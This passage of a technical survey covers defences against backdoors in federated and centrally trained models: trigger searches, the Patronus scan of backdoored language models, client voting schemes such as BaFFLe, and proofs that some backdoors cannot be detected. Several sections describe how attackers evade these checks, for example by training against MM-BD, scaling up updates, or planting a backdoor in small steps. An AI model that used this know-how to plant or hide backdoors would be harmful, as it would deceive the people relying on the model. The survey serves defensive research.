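The server could also generate images from the model. Wang, Xiang and colleagues cite reconstruction methods that do this through model inversion, which searches for inputs that the model strongly associates with a class. This avoids collecting data, but if the model has a backdoor, the images generated for the target class may contain traces of the trigger. Inversion can also reveal features of the training data, which raises a privacy question.

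The third option is to let the clients search, since they already have suitable data. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) describes a federated defence that does this. Each honest client receives the global model and reconstructs triggers using its own images. It stamps these triggers on some of its images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model on both the stamped and the ordinary images, which teaches it to ignore the triggers. The client then sends back a normal update, which the server averages with the others. The server needs no images and doesn't have to decide which clients to trust.

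Because clients' data are non-IID, many clients lack examples of some classes. FLIP therefore searches for triggers between pairs of classes. If a client has more than five images of both cats and dogs, it looks for a patch that turns cats into dogs and another that does the reverse. If it has only cats, it searches only for the first. To save computation, each client also stores the mask sizes from earlier rounds locally and uses them to concentrate on promising pairs.

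When the model is in use, FLIP can also reject inputs that the model classifies with low confidence. The extra training lowers the model's confidence on triggered images, so the filter rejects some that the model would otherwise still assign to the target class.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP on federated models trained on non-IID data. They used 100 clients and selected ten in each round, four of them attackers. The attacks began after the model had converged. In one version, each attacker took part once. In the other, attackers took part in every round, and only this version used the confidence filter. All figures are percentages.

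| Attack and dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLIP | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, MNIST | 80.1 | 0.1 | 97.6 | 96.1 |
| Once, Fashion-MNIST | 96.7 | 3.2 | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| Once, CIFAR-10 | 80.5 | 7.8 | 77.5 | 73.4 |
| Every round, MNIST | 100.0 | 1.9 | 98.7 | 96.6 |
| Every round, Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 17.7 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
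| Every round, CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 22.9 | 77.8 | 71.3 |

FLIP greatly reduced the success of the attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by up to seven points. Krum, an older method that compares clients' updates, cut attack success to 0.1% on MNIST and did about as well as FLIP on Fashion-MNIST, but its clean accuracy fell to 40% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' own results therefore only partly support their claim that all existing defences fail when attackers take part in every round. FLIP has the advantage of working reasonably well on all three datasets without inspecting any client's update.

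These results suggest that clients can reconstruct useful triggers from a federated global model, even with uneven data. The results don't include a detection rate, because FLIP repairs the model during training without testing whether it has a backdoor. Some of the benefit may also come from training on altered images, whether or not the alterations resemble the attacker's trigger.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their defence helps if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. The proof covers a linear classifier with one honest and one malicious client. How close the two triggers must be depends on the real one, so a defender who doesn't have it can't check whether the condition holds.

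A server could turn the same search into a test by asking clients to report the size of the smallest mask for each class. It could then take the median of the reports and calculate an anomaly index. This would need no stored updates. However, a malicious client could report a large mask for its own target class, and for rare classes there might be too few honest reports to offset the false one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this variant.

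### Triggers that break the assumptions

Each search relies on an assumption about how a backdoor behaves. Published results may make these assumptions look safer than they are. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, mostly against simple, visible patches. When they retested some of the defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

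**Large triggers.** Neural Cleanse flags unusually small masks, so it can miss a large trigger. In the ten-class example, a mask of 80 instead of 18 would have an index of 1.9, just under the cut-off. On 32-by-32-pixel images of German traffic signs, Wang, Yao and colleagues could not detect white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on the size of the other classes' masks. It was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the model with 1,283 faces. MM-BD doesn't measure the size of the trigger, so it avoids this problem.

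Both methods can fail when a model has several target classes, because they need enough unaffected classes to establish what is normal. In the example, the index would still flag the masks of size 18 if there were four of them among the ten, but with five, the median would fall halfway between the two groups and no mask would look unusual. In practice the limit can be lower. Wang, Yao and colleagues could detect up to three infected classes out of ten for handwritten digits, and about eight out of 43 for traffic signs. This matters in federated learning, where unrelated attackers might each choose a different target. If every class is a target, MM-BD has no normal class left. Its margins still separated the affected classes from those of clean models, but only when the researchers had clean models for comparison.

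**Distributed triggers.** Reconstruction can still work when a trigger is split among clients. The mask penalty counts pixels and ignores whether they touch, so four separate pieces are penalized no more than one block of the same total size. Lian and colleagues found that single pieces often work almost as well as the whole trigger, which should make the search easier because one piece needs a smaller mask. However, when Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine white squares in different places, all with the same target class, a single run found only one of them. Someone who repairs the model against that square leaves the others active and has to search again. Methods that expect one compact patch have a further problem, because the pieces are separate.

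**Triggers for only some classes.** A backdoor might affect only images of stop signs. No small patch then moves every image into the target class, so the standard search may find nothing. Wang, Yao and colleagues detected one such backdoor by searching each pair of classes separately. This requires 90 searches instead of ten for ten classes, and more than 1.6 million for 1,283 classes. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the computation, but did not test one.

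**Input-dependent triggers.** An attacker can train a second network to generate a different pattern for each image, and train the classifier to ignore a pattern made for another image. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on all images, which may not exist here. Another attack, WaNet, warps the image slightly. The formula for stamping a mask can replace or blend pixels but not move them, so it can't describe this trigger. MM-BD detected eight of ten models with generated patterns and all ten with WaNet. Wang, Xiang and colleagues think this is because the altered images still share features inside the network, even when their pixels differ. These models were also trained centrally, and the attacker controlled the training process in both attacks.

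With **semantic and edge-case triggers**, the attacker adds nothing to the picture. If a model classifies Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, there may be no small patch that makes it classify birds and frogs as trucks too, so its mask for trucks can look normal. MM-BD might do better if the model reacts strongly to the airline's colours, but its main experiments don't include edge-case images. A clean model can also react strongly to a feature that nearly all images of a class share, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues say that telling these natural shortcuts from planted ones is an unsolved problem. They suspect that natural shortcuts explain MM-BD's weaker results on three-dimensional scans of objects, where it detected seven of ten backdoors and wrongly flagged two of ten clean models. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier tools that check individual inputs fail on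 semantic triggers and on triggers that transform a whole recording.

An attacker who knows about the test can also train a model to evade it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues did this to MM-BD by penalising the target class's margin while increasing the margins of the other classes. The resulting model had 89% clean accuracy and a 96% attack success rate, and its $p$-value was 0.34, far above the detection threshold. They consider the attack demanding because the attacker must control the whole training process and add a 642-minute step after 35 minutes of normal training. A federated client controls only its own training, and averaging would change whatever model it sends. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker could scale up an update until it nearly replaced the global model, so these limits may be less of an obstacle than they seem. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction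 Alignment Inspection* (2025) reports that recent federated attacks optimise the trigger itself to make it stealthier.

### Scanning language models

Reconstructing a trigger is harder for text than for images. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether this helps, but it can only change a word by replacing it with one of thousands of others. Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that MM-BD may perform poorly on language for this reason.

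In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search for triggers in language models that other people have pre-trained and published. They assume the attacker planted trigger words before publication and wants the backdoor to survive when users adapt the model to their own tasks. The defender has the weights and a small amount of clean text, but doesn't know the trigger words or whether there are any.

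The search relies on how trigger words change the model's internal representation of a sentence, the list of numbers it computes to encode the text. Tests on BERT, a common language model, compared representations using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. In a clean model, adding a trigger word left the representation almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.97. In a model with a backdoor, the similarity dropped to 0.08. The backdoor also made the representations of different sentences containing the same trigger nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.65 in the clean model.

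The method inserts several candidate words into clean sentences. It searches for candidates that make the model represent different sentences similarly, but far from the clean sentences and from sentences with other candidates. To replace a word, it uses the gradient to estimate how each of 7,000 listed words would affect the result, then swaps in the most promising one. Zhao and colleagues report that the method detected at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 language models. That figure doesn't show how often the method flags a clean model.

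None of these were federated models. Zhao and colleagues' attacker controls all of pre-training, whereas a federated attacker has to work through updates that the server averages with others. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the trigger words stay the same when users train the model further, while the backdoor's unusual outputs, which earlier scanners recorded, change. If this also holds over federated rounds, a server could scan the model once and keep checking the words it found as training continues.

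The backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted in a federated next-word predictor would be harder to find, because its trigger was a sentence opening of ordinary words. A search for single words that drastically change the representation of any sentence could miss every word in the trigger.

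## Comparing the model with its predecessors on clients' data

Trigger searches work best when one small pattern affects many images. A semantic backdoor may have no such pattern, but planting the backdoor can still change how the model handles ordinary images, and a defender who knows how the model used to behave might notice. BaFFLe, which Andreina and colleagues designed for semantic backdoors, looks for such changes by having clients compare recent global models, supplied by the server, on their private data.

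### How the clients vote

BaFFLe adds a vote to every training round:

1. After averaging, the server picks ten clients at random. It sends them the new global model and the 21 models it accepted most recently.
2. Each client runs all the models on its own labelled data and counts the errors for each class.
3. The client works out how the errors changed from each model to the next. If the latest change is an outlier, it votes to reject the new model.
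4. If at least $q$ clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and starts the next round from the previous one. Otherwise the new model joins the window and the oldest one drops out.

The client measures two kinds of error for each class $y$. The first, $s_y(f)$, is the share of its images that belong to $y$ but that model $f$ puts in another class. The second, $t_y(f)$, is the share that $f$ wrongly puts in $y$. For two successive models $f$ and $f'$, the change is

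$$v(f,f') = \big(\,s_y(f)-s_y(f'),\ \ t_y(f)-t_y(f')\,\big)_{\text{all classes } y}$$

With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers. A negative number means more errors than before. In the following invented example, a client has 100 images of cars, birds and frogs.

| Errors out of 100 images | Previous model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars put in another class | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Birds put in another class | 6 | 4 | +2 |
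| Frogs put in another class | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Images wrongly put in "car" | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Images wrongly put in "bird" | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Images wrongly put in "frog" | 5 | 2 | +3 |

Accuracy has dropped by only one point, from 86% to 85%, but the new model mistakes many more cars for birds.

To decide whether this is unusual, the client treats each change as a point in space and calculates its local outlier factor (LOF):

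$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{u \in N_k(v)} \frac{\rho(u)}{\rho(v)}$$

Here $N_k(v)$ is the set of the $k$ past changes nearest to $v$, and $\rho$ is the local density, roughly one divided by the average distance to a point's nearest neighbours. The factor is near 1 for a point inside a cluster and higher for an isolated point. In the example, the new change is about 9 units from zero, so its factor is about 3 if past changes cluster near zero and lie about 3 units from one another. With a window of 20 changes, Andreina and colleagues set $k$ to 10, and the client votes to reject if the new factor is higher than the average factor of the last five accepted changes.

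This rule is strict, since a good model can easily be slightly more unusual than average, but the vote compensates for the strictness. If each of ten clients independently objected to 20% of good models, five or more would object to the same good model only about 3% of the time. Andreina and colleagues tried values of $q$ from 3 to 9 and recommend 5 to 7.

### Results on two image datasets

The experiments used 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on FEMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters. Ten clients trained in each round, on moderately uneven data. Once the model was stable, with over 90% accuracy, a single malicious client sent a scaled-up update in three rounds. On CIFAR-10, this attack made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST, it made the model label an entire class as another.

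The table gives results for votes by clients alone, with $q = 5$. All figures are percentages, and the ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

| Changes in the window | CIFAR-10, good models rejected | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | FEMNIST, good models rejected | FEMNIST, attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1 | 0–10 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
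| 30 | 0–2.1 | 20–60 | 0 | 0–10 |

Andreina and colleagues report as their main finding that, with a window of 20, the clients caught every attack and false positives stayed below 5%. A server testing alone on its own share of the CIFAR-10 data also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of good models, so the clients' votes mainly reduced false alarms.

The 100% detection rate is uncertain because each setting had at most 15 attacks, three in each of five runs. A method that misses 15% of attacks would still catch 15 in a row about 9% of the time. Andreina and colleagues also chose the window length after seeing these results. An operator can measure the false alarm rate in a clean trial run, but can't count missed attacks without staging some. On FEMNIST, a window of ten would have produced no false alarms but missed every attack.

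The FEMNIST attack was also easy to see, and all the clients noticed it. It made the model misclassify a whole class, including ordinary images, so it was not hidden the way a backdoor normally is. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence, because none of the clients who voted had any of the attacker's striped-background images.

### What the server has to keep

BaFFLe requires the server to collect a history during training, but only of global models. The server can compute each model from that round's combined update, so the method works with secure aggregation. The server also doesn't need a record of who took part in past rounds. In the notation used earlier, $A$ contains recent global models and the clients' current votes, but no stored updates.

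The models in the experiments were about 10 megabytes each, so the window takes up about 210 megabytes on the server. Sending it to the clients is a greater burden. Andreina and colleagues estimate that each client downloads about 200 megabytes in each round it takes part in, and they expect compression to cut this to 20. To avoid an extra exchange of messages, the clients picked to train in a round first vote on the model they have just received, and train it only if they find nothing wrong.

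### A backdoor inside the window

The test relies on the models in the window being clean. To see what happens when early ones are not, Andreina and colleagues trained a model from scratch and poisoned it at rounds 100 and 300, before they switched on the defence, BaFFLe, at round 530. Both backdoors faded within a round on CIFAR-10 and more slowly on FEMNIST. The attacker then attacked repeatedly until round 680, and BaFFLe missed only one of these attacks.

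This shows that BaFFLe can recover from early poisoning that has worn off, but not what happens when every model in the window has a working backdoor. Then the errors would change little from one model to the next, and the clients would have no reason to object. They might even object to a repair. LOF measures how far a change is from earlier ones, whether errors rise or fall, so a sudden drop in errors can look as suspicious as an attack.

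An attacker could exploit the same weakness by building a backdoor in small steps, each no larger than the normal variation between rounds. Andreina and colleagues tested only attacks that plant the whole backdoor in one round.

### Dishonest voters

Malicious clients can vote too. They can approve a poisoned model, or object to good ones to stop the training. Andreina and colleagues derive limits on $q$ that allow for both. Written with separate error rates for the two kinds of honest mistake, the limits are

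$$m + b\,(n-m) \;<\; q \;\le\; a\,(n-m)$$

Here $n$ clients vote and $m$ of them are dishonest. Of the honest ones, a share $a$ recognise a poisoned model and a share $b$ wrongly object to a good one. The left side ensures that dishonest and mistaken voters cannot block a good model, and the right side that honest voters can reject a poisoned one on their own.

Andreina and colleagues estimate that if half the honest voters recognise an attack, a panel of ten can tolerate at most three dishonest ones. This estimate assumes that honest voters never object to a good model ($b = 0$). If they object to 20% of good models, the limit drops to two. With a quorum of five, three clients who always object can block a good model if two honest voters also object by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, a good model is blocked 42% of the time.

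Random selection makes a dishonest panel unlikely in any one round, but training has many rounds. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, a panel of ten will include at least four of them about once every 120 rounds.

An attacker can also stall training without lying in any vote. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that if the averaged model is poisoned in every round, rejecting it every time amounts to a denial of service. With ten malicious clients among 100, about two thirds of rounds would include at least one, and if they all attacked whenever the server picked them, a perfect detector would discard all of those rounds. *FLShield* instead blends similar updates into several intermediate models, has clients test them, and averages only the updates used in the better half of those models. This keeps training going but requires someone to combine individual updates in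 a controlled way, which ordinary secure aggregation doesn't allow.

### Uneven data and triggers nobody has

A client with few images of a class can learn little about the model's errors on that class. The error shares are fractions of all the client's images, so if two of its 500 images show cars, misclassifying both changes the car error by only 0.4 percentage points. A client with no cars can't measure that error, though it may still detect that more of its other images are classified as birds. Andreina and colleagues' clients had on average about 500 images each on CIFAR-10 and 200 on FEMNIST. Their experiments don't cover clients with only one or two classes, like those McMahan and colleagues created from MNIST, so it is unclear how well a panel of such clients would vote.

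Random selection also gives less protection in a small federation. If only five hospitals train a model, each vote counts twice as much as on a panel of ten, and the attacker will be among the voters in most rounds.

If no client has an image containing the trigger, the test can detect a backdoor only through its side effects on other images. Teaching a model that cars in front of stripes are birds may also change its answers for a few ordinary cars. Andreina and colleagues argue that an attacker can't fully prevent this, because the attacker would have to tune the backdoor against private data they have never seen. They tested the argument with an attacker who knew the defence and crafted updates that passed the same check on the attacker's own data. BaFFLe caught all of these attacks when the clients and the server voted together. It missed 11% in one of the three data splits when only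 the clients voted, and a third in two of the splits when only the server tested the model.

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, reject the assumption behind this. They argue that a backdoor need not change any prediction on normal data, since the attacker will always try to make the model's final output look normal. In their CIFAR-10 test, they gave BaFFLe 30 clean rounds to build up a history, then attacked with updates trained to stay close to honest ones. The backdoor succeeded 80% of the time. Rieger and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their model was less mature than Andreina and colleagues'. Errors in a less mature model vary more from round to round, which may have hidden the attack. The result is still a serious warning, because Andreina and colleagues' perfect scores come from few attacks under more favourable conditions.

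A patch trigger may leave even fewer traces, since ordinary photographs don't have anything like a coloured square in one corner. Andreina and colleagues tuned their check to semantic backdoors and expect other types to need different checks. The voting procedure would allow this, because the server counts votes regardless of how clients reach them. A client could run a trigger search on the new model instead of counting errors, and would then need no earlier models.

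### One check at the end

BaFFLe is hard to adapt into a single test of the finished model because it detects a backdoor at the moment it enters. If clients run it once, after the last round, they learn only whether that round changed the errors in an unusual way. A backdoor planted 500 rounds earlier would already be present in all 21 models in the window.

Comparing the final model with a much older one doesn't solve this either, because the older model will differ for legitimate reasons. Andreina and colleagues warn that including models that are too old can make clients reject a genuine update.

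A server that has archived every global model could replay the test for each past round. At about 10 megabytes a model, each client would have to download some 20 gigabytes for a 2,000-round run. The server could avoid these downloads by testing on proxy data. But it would then flag between 230 and 390 good rounds, at the false alarm rates that Andreina and colleagues measured for a server testing alone. Replaying the test might still help to date a backdoor already found by other means.

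### Comparing clients' models with one another

A defender can also look for disagreement between models from the same round, which requires no history. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*, do this with a method called DifFense. The server runs it on the clients' models before averaging:

1. Take a few ordinary images of one class and record each model's average prediction.
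2. Sort the models into two groups with similar predictions.
3. Change the pixels slightly so that the two groups disagree more. Repeat steps 1 to 3 twenty times.
4. Give each model in the smaller group a score equal to the distance between the groups. Give the others a score based on how spread out the larger group is.
5. Do the same for the other classes, average each model's scores, and leave out any model whose average is an outlier.

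An attacker's model tends to give the target class an abnormally high score on the altered images, a difference that ordinary images don't show.

Kim and colleagues tested DifFense with 50 clients, ten per round, on moderately uneven data. When one attacker planted a semantic backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, the attack success rate averaged over training was 0.4% with DifFense and 14.9% without a defence. Final accuracy was about the same in both cases. The method never missed an attacker, but it wrongly excluded 4% to 9% of honest models. It needed only 20 images, which could all come from one class. The results depended heavily on the outlier rule. One standard rule based on the median missed every attacker, and another excluded 23% of honest models.

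DifFense must run before aggregation, because once the server has averaged the clients' models, there are no separate models left to compare. Kim and colleagues say that it works when updates are encrypted, as long as the server can feed images into each client's model and see the predictions. Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't give the server that access, and step 3 also requires the server to know how each prediction would change if the pixels changed.

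The same search could in principle look for images on which a new global model and its predecessors disagree. Kim and colleagues did not try this, but it would combine DifFense's generated images with BaFFLe's use of earlier models and might reveal a backdoor that the clients' own images don't.

### Later uses of client feedback

More recent methods still test on clients' data, but most no longer test the averaged model. Rieger and colleagues' CrowdGuard sends each client's model to other clients, who run it on their own data and examine both its predictions and the responses of its internal layers. In nearly all their experiments, it identified every poisoned model and accepted every honest one, even with 49 attackers among 100 clients. To keep the models private, the clients run the examination in a secure area of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read, so they need hardware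 that supports this.

*FIDELIS* (2025) describes a system in which clients vote on every update, and an update needs more than half the votes to enter the average. In *Federated Testing (FedTest)* (2025), clients score one another's models, and the server combines scores from many rounds so that a few false ones have little effect. This does require a participant record, but it is small because the server stores scores instead of updates.

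*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test individual updates without revealing them. Clients split their updates and some of their validation data into random-looking shares and send these to several computers, which jointly calculate how accurate one client's model is on another client's data. If most of the computers are honest, none of them sees the update or the data. Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly against attacks that lower accuracy. A backdoor doesn't noticeably lower accuracy, so their results are little evidence of whether such a check would catch one.

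*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) is the work most relevant to backdoors. It introduces ARGUS, a defence for use when models are trained without a server and participants exchange them directly with their neighbours. Each participant searches every model it receives for a trigger, using at most one of its own images per class. If it finds a trigger, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found in the same model, and rejects the model only if enough of them report a similar pattern.

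The comparison addresses uneven data across participants. A participant who searches an honest model may find a false trigger, but its shape depends on that participant's own images, so two participants will usually find different ones. If the model has a real backdoor, their searches tend to find the same trigger. Biswas and colleagues report that ARGUS cut attack success from over 70% to below 7% in all their settings. Accuracy stayed within five points of that of a defence that knew who the attackers were. When participants relied on their own searches alone, they rejected so many honest models that accuracy dropped sharply.

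ARGUS assumes that all the attackers share a small patch and that there are enough honest neighbours to confirm it. Biswas and colleagues apply ARGUS to individual models, but a federated server could ask clients to search the global model for patterns, and then compare the ones they send back. This would make lying harder than in a simple vote, because a malicious client trying to block a good model would have to send a pattern that matched what honest clients had found.

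## What a passed test does and does not show

Every test of a finished model misses some backdoors and flags some clean models, so a result only changes how likely it is that the model has a backdoor. How much a defender should trust the result depends on the test's error rates and on how common backdoors are among the kind of models being tested.

### What a pass and an alarm are worth

Suppose that 2% of federated models have a backdoor, and that a test catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, 200 have a backdoor, of which the test flags 180 and misses 20. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 clean models and passes the other 9,310. So about 27% of the flagged models (180 of 670) have a backdoor, compared with about 0.2% of the models that pass (20 of 9,330).

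Now suppose the attackers use a type of trigger that the test's designers did not foresee, and the test catches only 30% of the backdoors. It then misses 140, and about 1.5% of the models that pass have a backdoor. The figure was 2% before the test, so the defender has learned very little.

In general, a pass changes the odds of a backdoor like this:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-a}$$

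$d$ is the share of backdoors the test detects, and $a$ is the share of clean models it flags. The fraction is about 0.11 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. If the fraction equals 1, the test is worthless.

The 2% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. Wan and colleagues write that there have been no widely reported backdoor attacks on wireless federated learning, which could mean that attacks are rare or that victims don't notice them. The starting figure matters a great deal, especially for alarms:

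| Models with a backdoor before testing | Alarms that are right, test catches 90% | Passed models with a backdoor, test catches 90% | Passed models with a backdoor, test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% | 16% |

If most alarms are false, an alarm justifies a closer look before anyone discards the model or accuses a client. Even a confirmed weakness may be a natural shortcut the model has learned, not the work of an attacker. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. They found that such shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, are common and that an attacker can potentially exploit them just like planted triggers.

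### Where the error rates come from

A defender usually takes $d$ and $a$ from the paper that introduced the test. The detection rate there applies to the attacks that the test's developers tried, so it is closer to the 90% in the example than to the 30%. In the review of 183 papers mentioned earlier, Abad and colleagues found that most defences had been tested against between one and five attacks. None of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021. Some attackers design backdoors to pass known tests, yet only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

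Researchers often don't report a defence's false alarm rate. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) observes that researchers evaluate almost all defences only on models with backdoors. A high detection rate on those models means little, since a test that flagged every model would score 100%. Abad and colleagues likewise found that most papers don't discuss how a defence affects a clean model, although reporting has improved.

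Even when researchers test clean models, they may test too few. A test that raises no false alarms on 30 clean models could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 10%, because a test with that rate would pass all 30 about 5% of the time. If the false alarm rate in the first example were 10% instead of 5%, only about 16% of the alarms would be right.

Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments on about 15 defences. In one experiment, they planted backdoors in ten models per setting and tried three detectors, including Neural Cleanse. The detectors found backdoors from two attacks but missed those from Narcissus, which leaves all training labels correct. They also repeated the same attack ten times against each defence. For more than half of the defences, the attack success rate varied widely between runs, so a good result from a single run may be partly luck.

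Some defences also damaged models that had no backdoor. On CIFAR-100 models trained without poisoned data, one defence reduced average clean accuracy to 3.6%, while several others kept it above 70%. Abad and colleagues tested only on images, and they used each defence's default settings, which may underestimate defences that need tuning. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily tune a defence to it.

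TrojAI avoided one of these problems by having separate teams evaluate the detectors on models withheld from the developers. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. Detectors that look for statistical anomalies in the weights were faster, but worked best on small models with reference models for comparison. Reese and colleagues also found that a technique developed for images often failed on text, so anyone training a keyboard model can't assume that a detection rate measured on photographs will apply to it.

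A second test helps only if it misses different backdoors than the first. Two tests that each miss 10% of backdoors would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. But if both look for small patches, both will probably miss a large one. The second test would then double the chances of a false alarm for almost no benefit.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better evaluation would give defenders more accurate error rates, but for some backdoors no practical test has useful ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $T$ flags the tampered model $\tilde h$ and an honestly trained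 model $h$ almost equally often:

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem's size. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. In the notation above, $d$ and $a$ are practically equal, so the fraction is 1. If 2% of models had such a backdoor before the test, 2% of those that passed would still have one.

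Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in three settings:

| What the tester can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to chosen inputs | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| The weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| The weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard |

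Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and the planted clique problem involves finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network. Researchers widely believe that one-way functions exist and that both kinds of problem are hard to solve, but nobody has proved any of these assumptions.

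The broadest result, from Goldwasser and colleagues, applies to arbitrary classifiers. They prove that even a server that holds the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the tampered and original models differ, so a search for the trigger would fail. They don't claim that the backdoor is invisible to someone who inspects the weights, which might still reveal that something had been added.

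The other two results apply even when the tester has the weights, but only to simple networks whose first layer is set randomly and never trained. Engineers normally train every layer of a deep network. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems also don't show that a malicious federated client could plant an undetectable backdoor. Their attacker runs the whole of training, or at least supplies its random numbers, but a client controls only its own updates, and the server normally chooses the starting weights. They think that an attacker who merely poisons the data would probably fail to make a backdoor undetectable.

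The objection doesn't rule out a client planting such a backdoor, because a client that scales up its update has far more control than one that only mislabels pictures. It also assumes that the server is honest and the starting model is trustworthy. If twenty hospitals hire a company to run their server, or start with a model downloaded from a stranger, they are in much the same position as Goldwasser and colleagues' customer.

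### No single test for every backdoor

Pichler and colleagues study an attacker who is closer to a malicious client. This attacker replaces some of the training examples, and someone else trains the model by a standard method. The defender gets the model and some additional clean examples, and must decide whether the training data were poisoned. Pichler and colleagues ask whether one detector can do this for every possible combination of clean and poisoned data, without knowing anything about the attack.

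They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, any such detector faces some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number of possible examples is finite but large, the detector needs an enormous training set to do better. For an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the required number of training examples grows roughly as

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\log\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

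$|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible examples, and $\beta$ is how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, $N$ has about 3,700 digits.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Clean examples are spread evenly over all the possibilities, and the attacker draws only from a secret 1% of them. Any poisoned example could equally be a clean one, so the only sign of the attack is that examples repeat sooner than they would in clean data, but with so many possibilities, none will repeat.

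The theorem holds even if the defender has the entire training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. In Pichler and colleagues' setting, a record of past updates would add nothing, because anyone with the training data could recompute them. In federated training, the poisoned examples come from a few clients instead of being scattered at random, and a record might expose this. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that stored updates would make a universal test possible.

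Pichler and colleagues proved that a detector that assumes nothing about the attack cannot work in general unless the set of possible inputs is very small. This is a worst-case result, and real photographs make up a tiny, highly structured part of all possible images. They stress that detection can work in specific scenarios, as published methods have shown. But a detector has to assume something about the attack. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the backdoor's trigger covers only a small part of the image. A passed test is evidence only against backdoors that fit the detector's assumption.

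### Checking inputs instead of the model

A defender who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal model $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. An input $x^*$, drawn at random from that distribution, becomes the trigger.
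3. The attacker builds a second model $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$, but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

The random choice in step 2 makes defence possible. If attackers could pick their own trigger, they could make the two cases look the same.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by retraining. The defender has the suspect model label a modest number of random inputs, trains a new model on them, and compares the two models' answers on the input in question. A small sample rarely includes an input that the backdoor affects, so the new model usually gives the original answer. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect one. The best achievable probability of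 winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of models is: it is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In Christiano and colleagues' proof, the chance of losing is at most about $15 \cdot \mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon$. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

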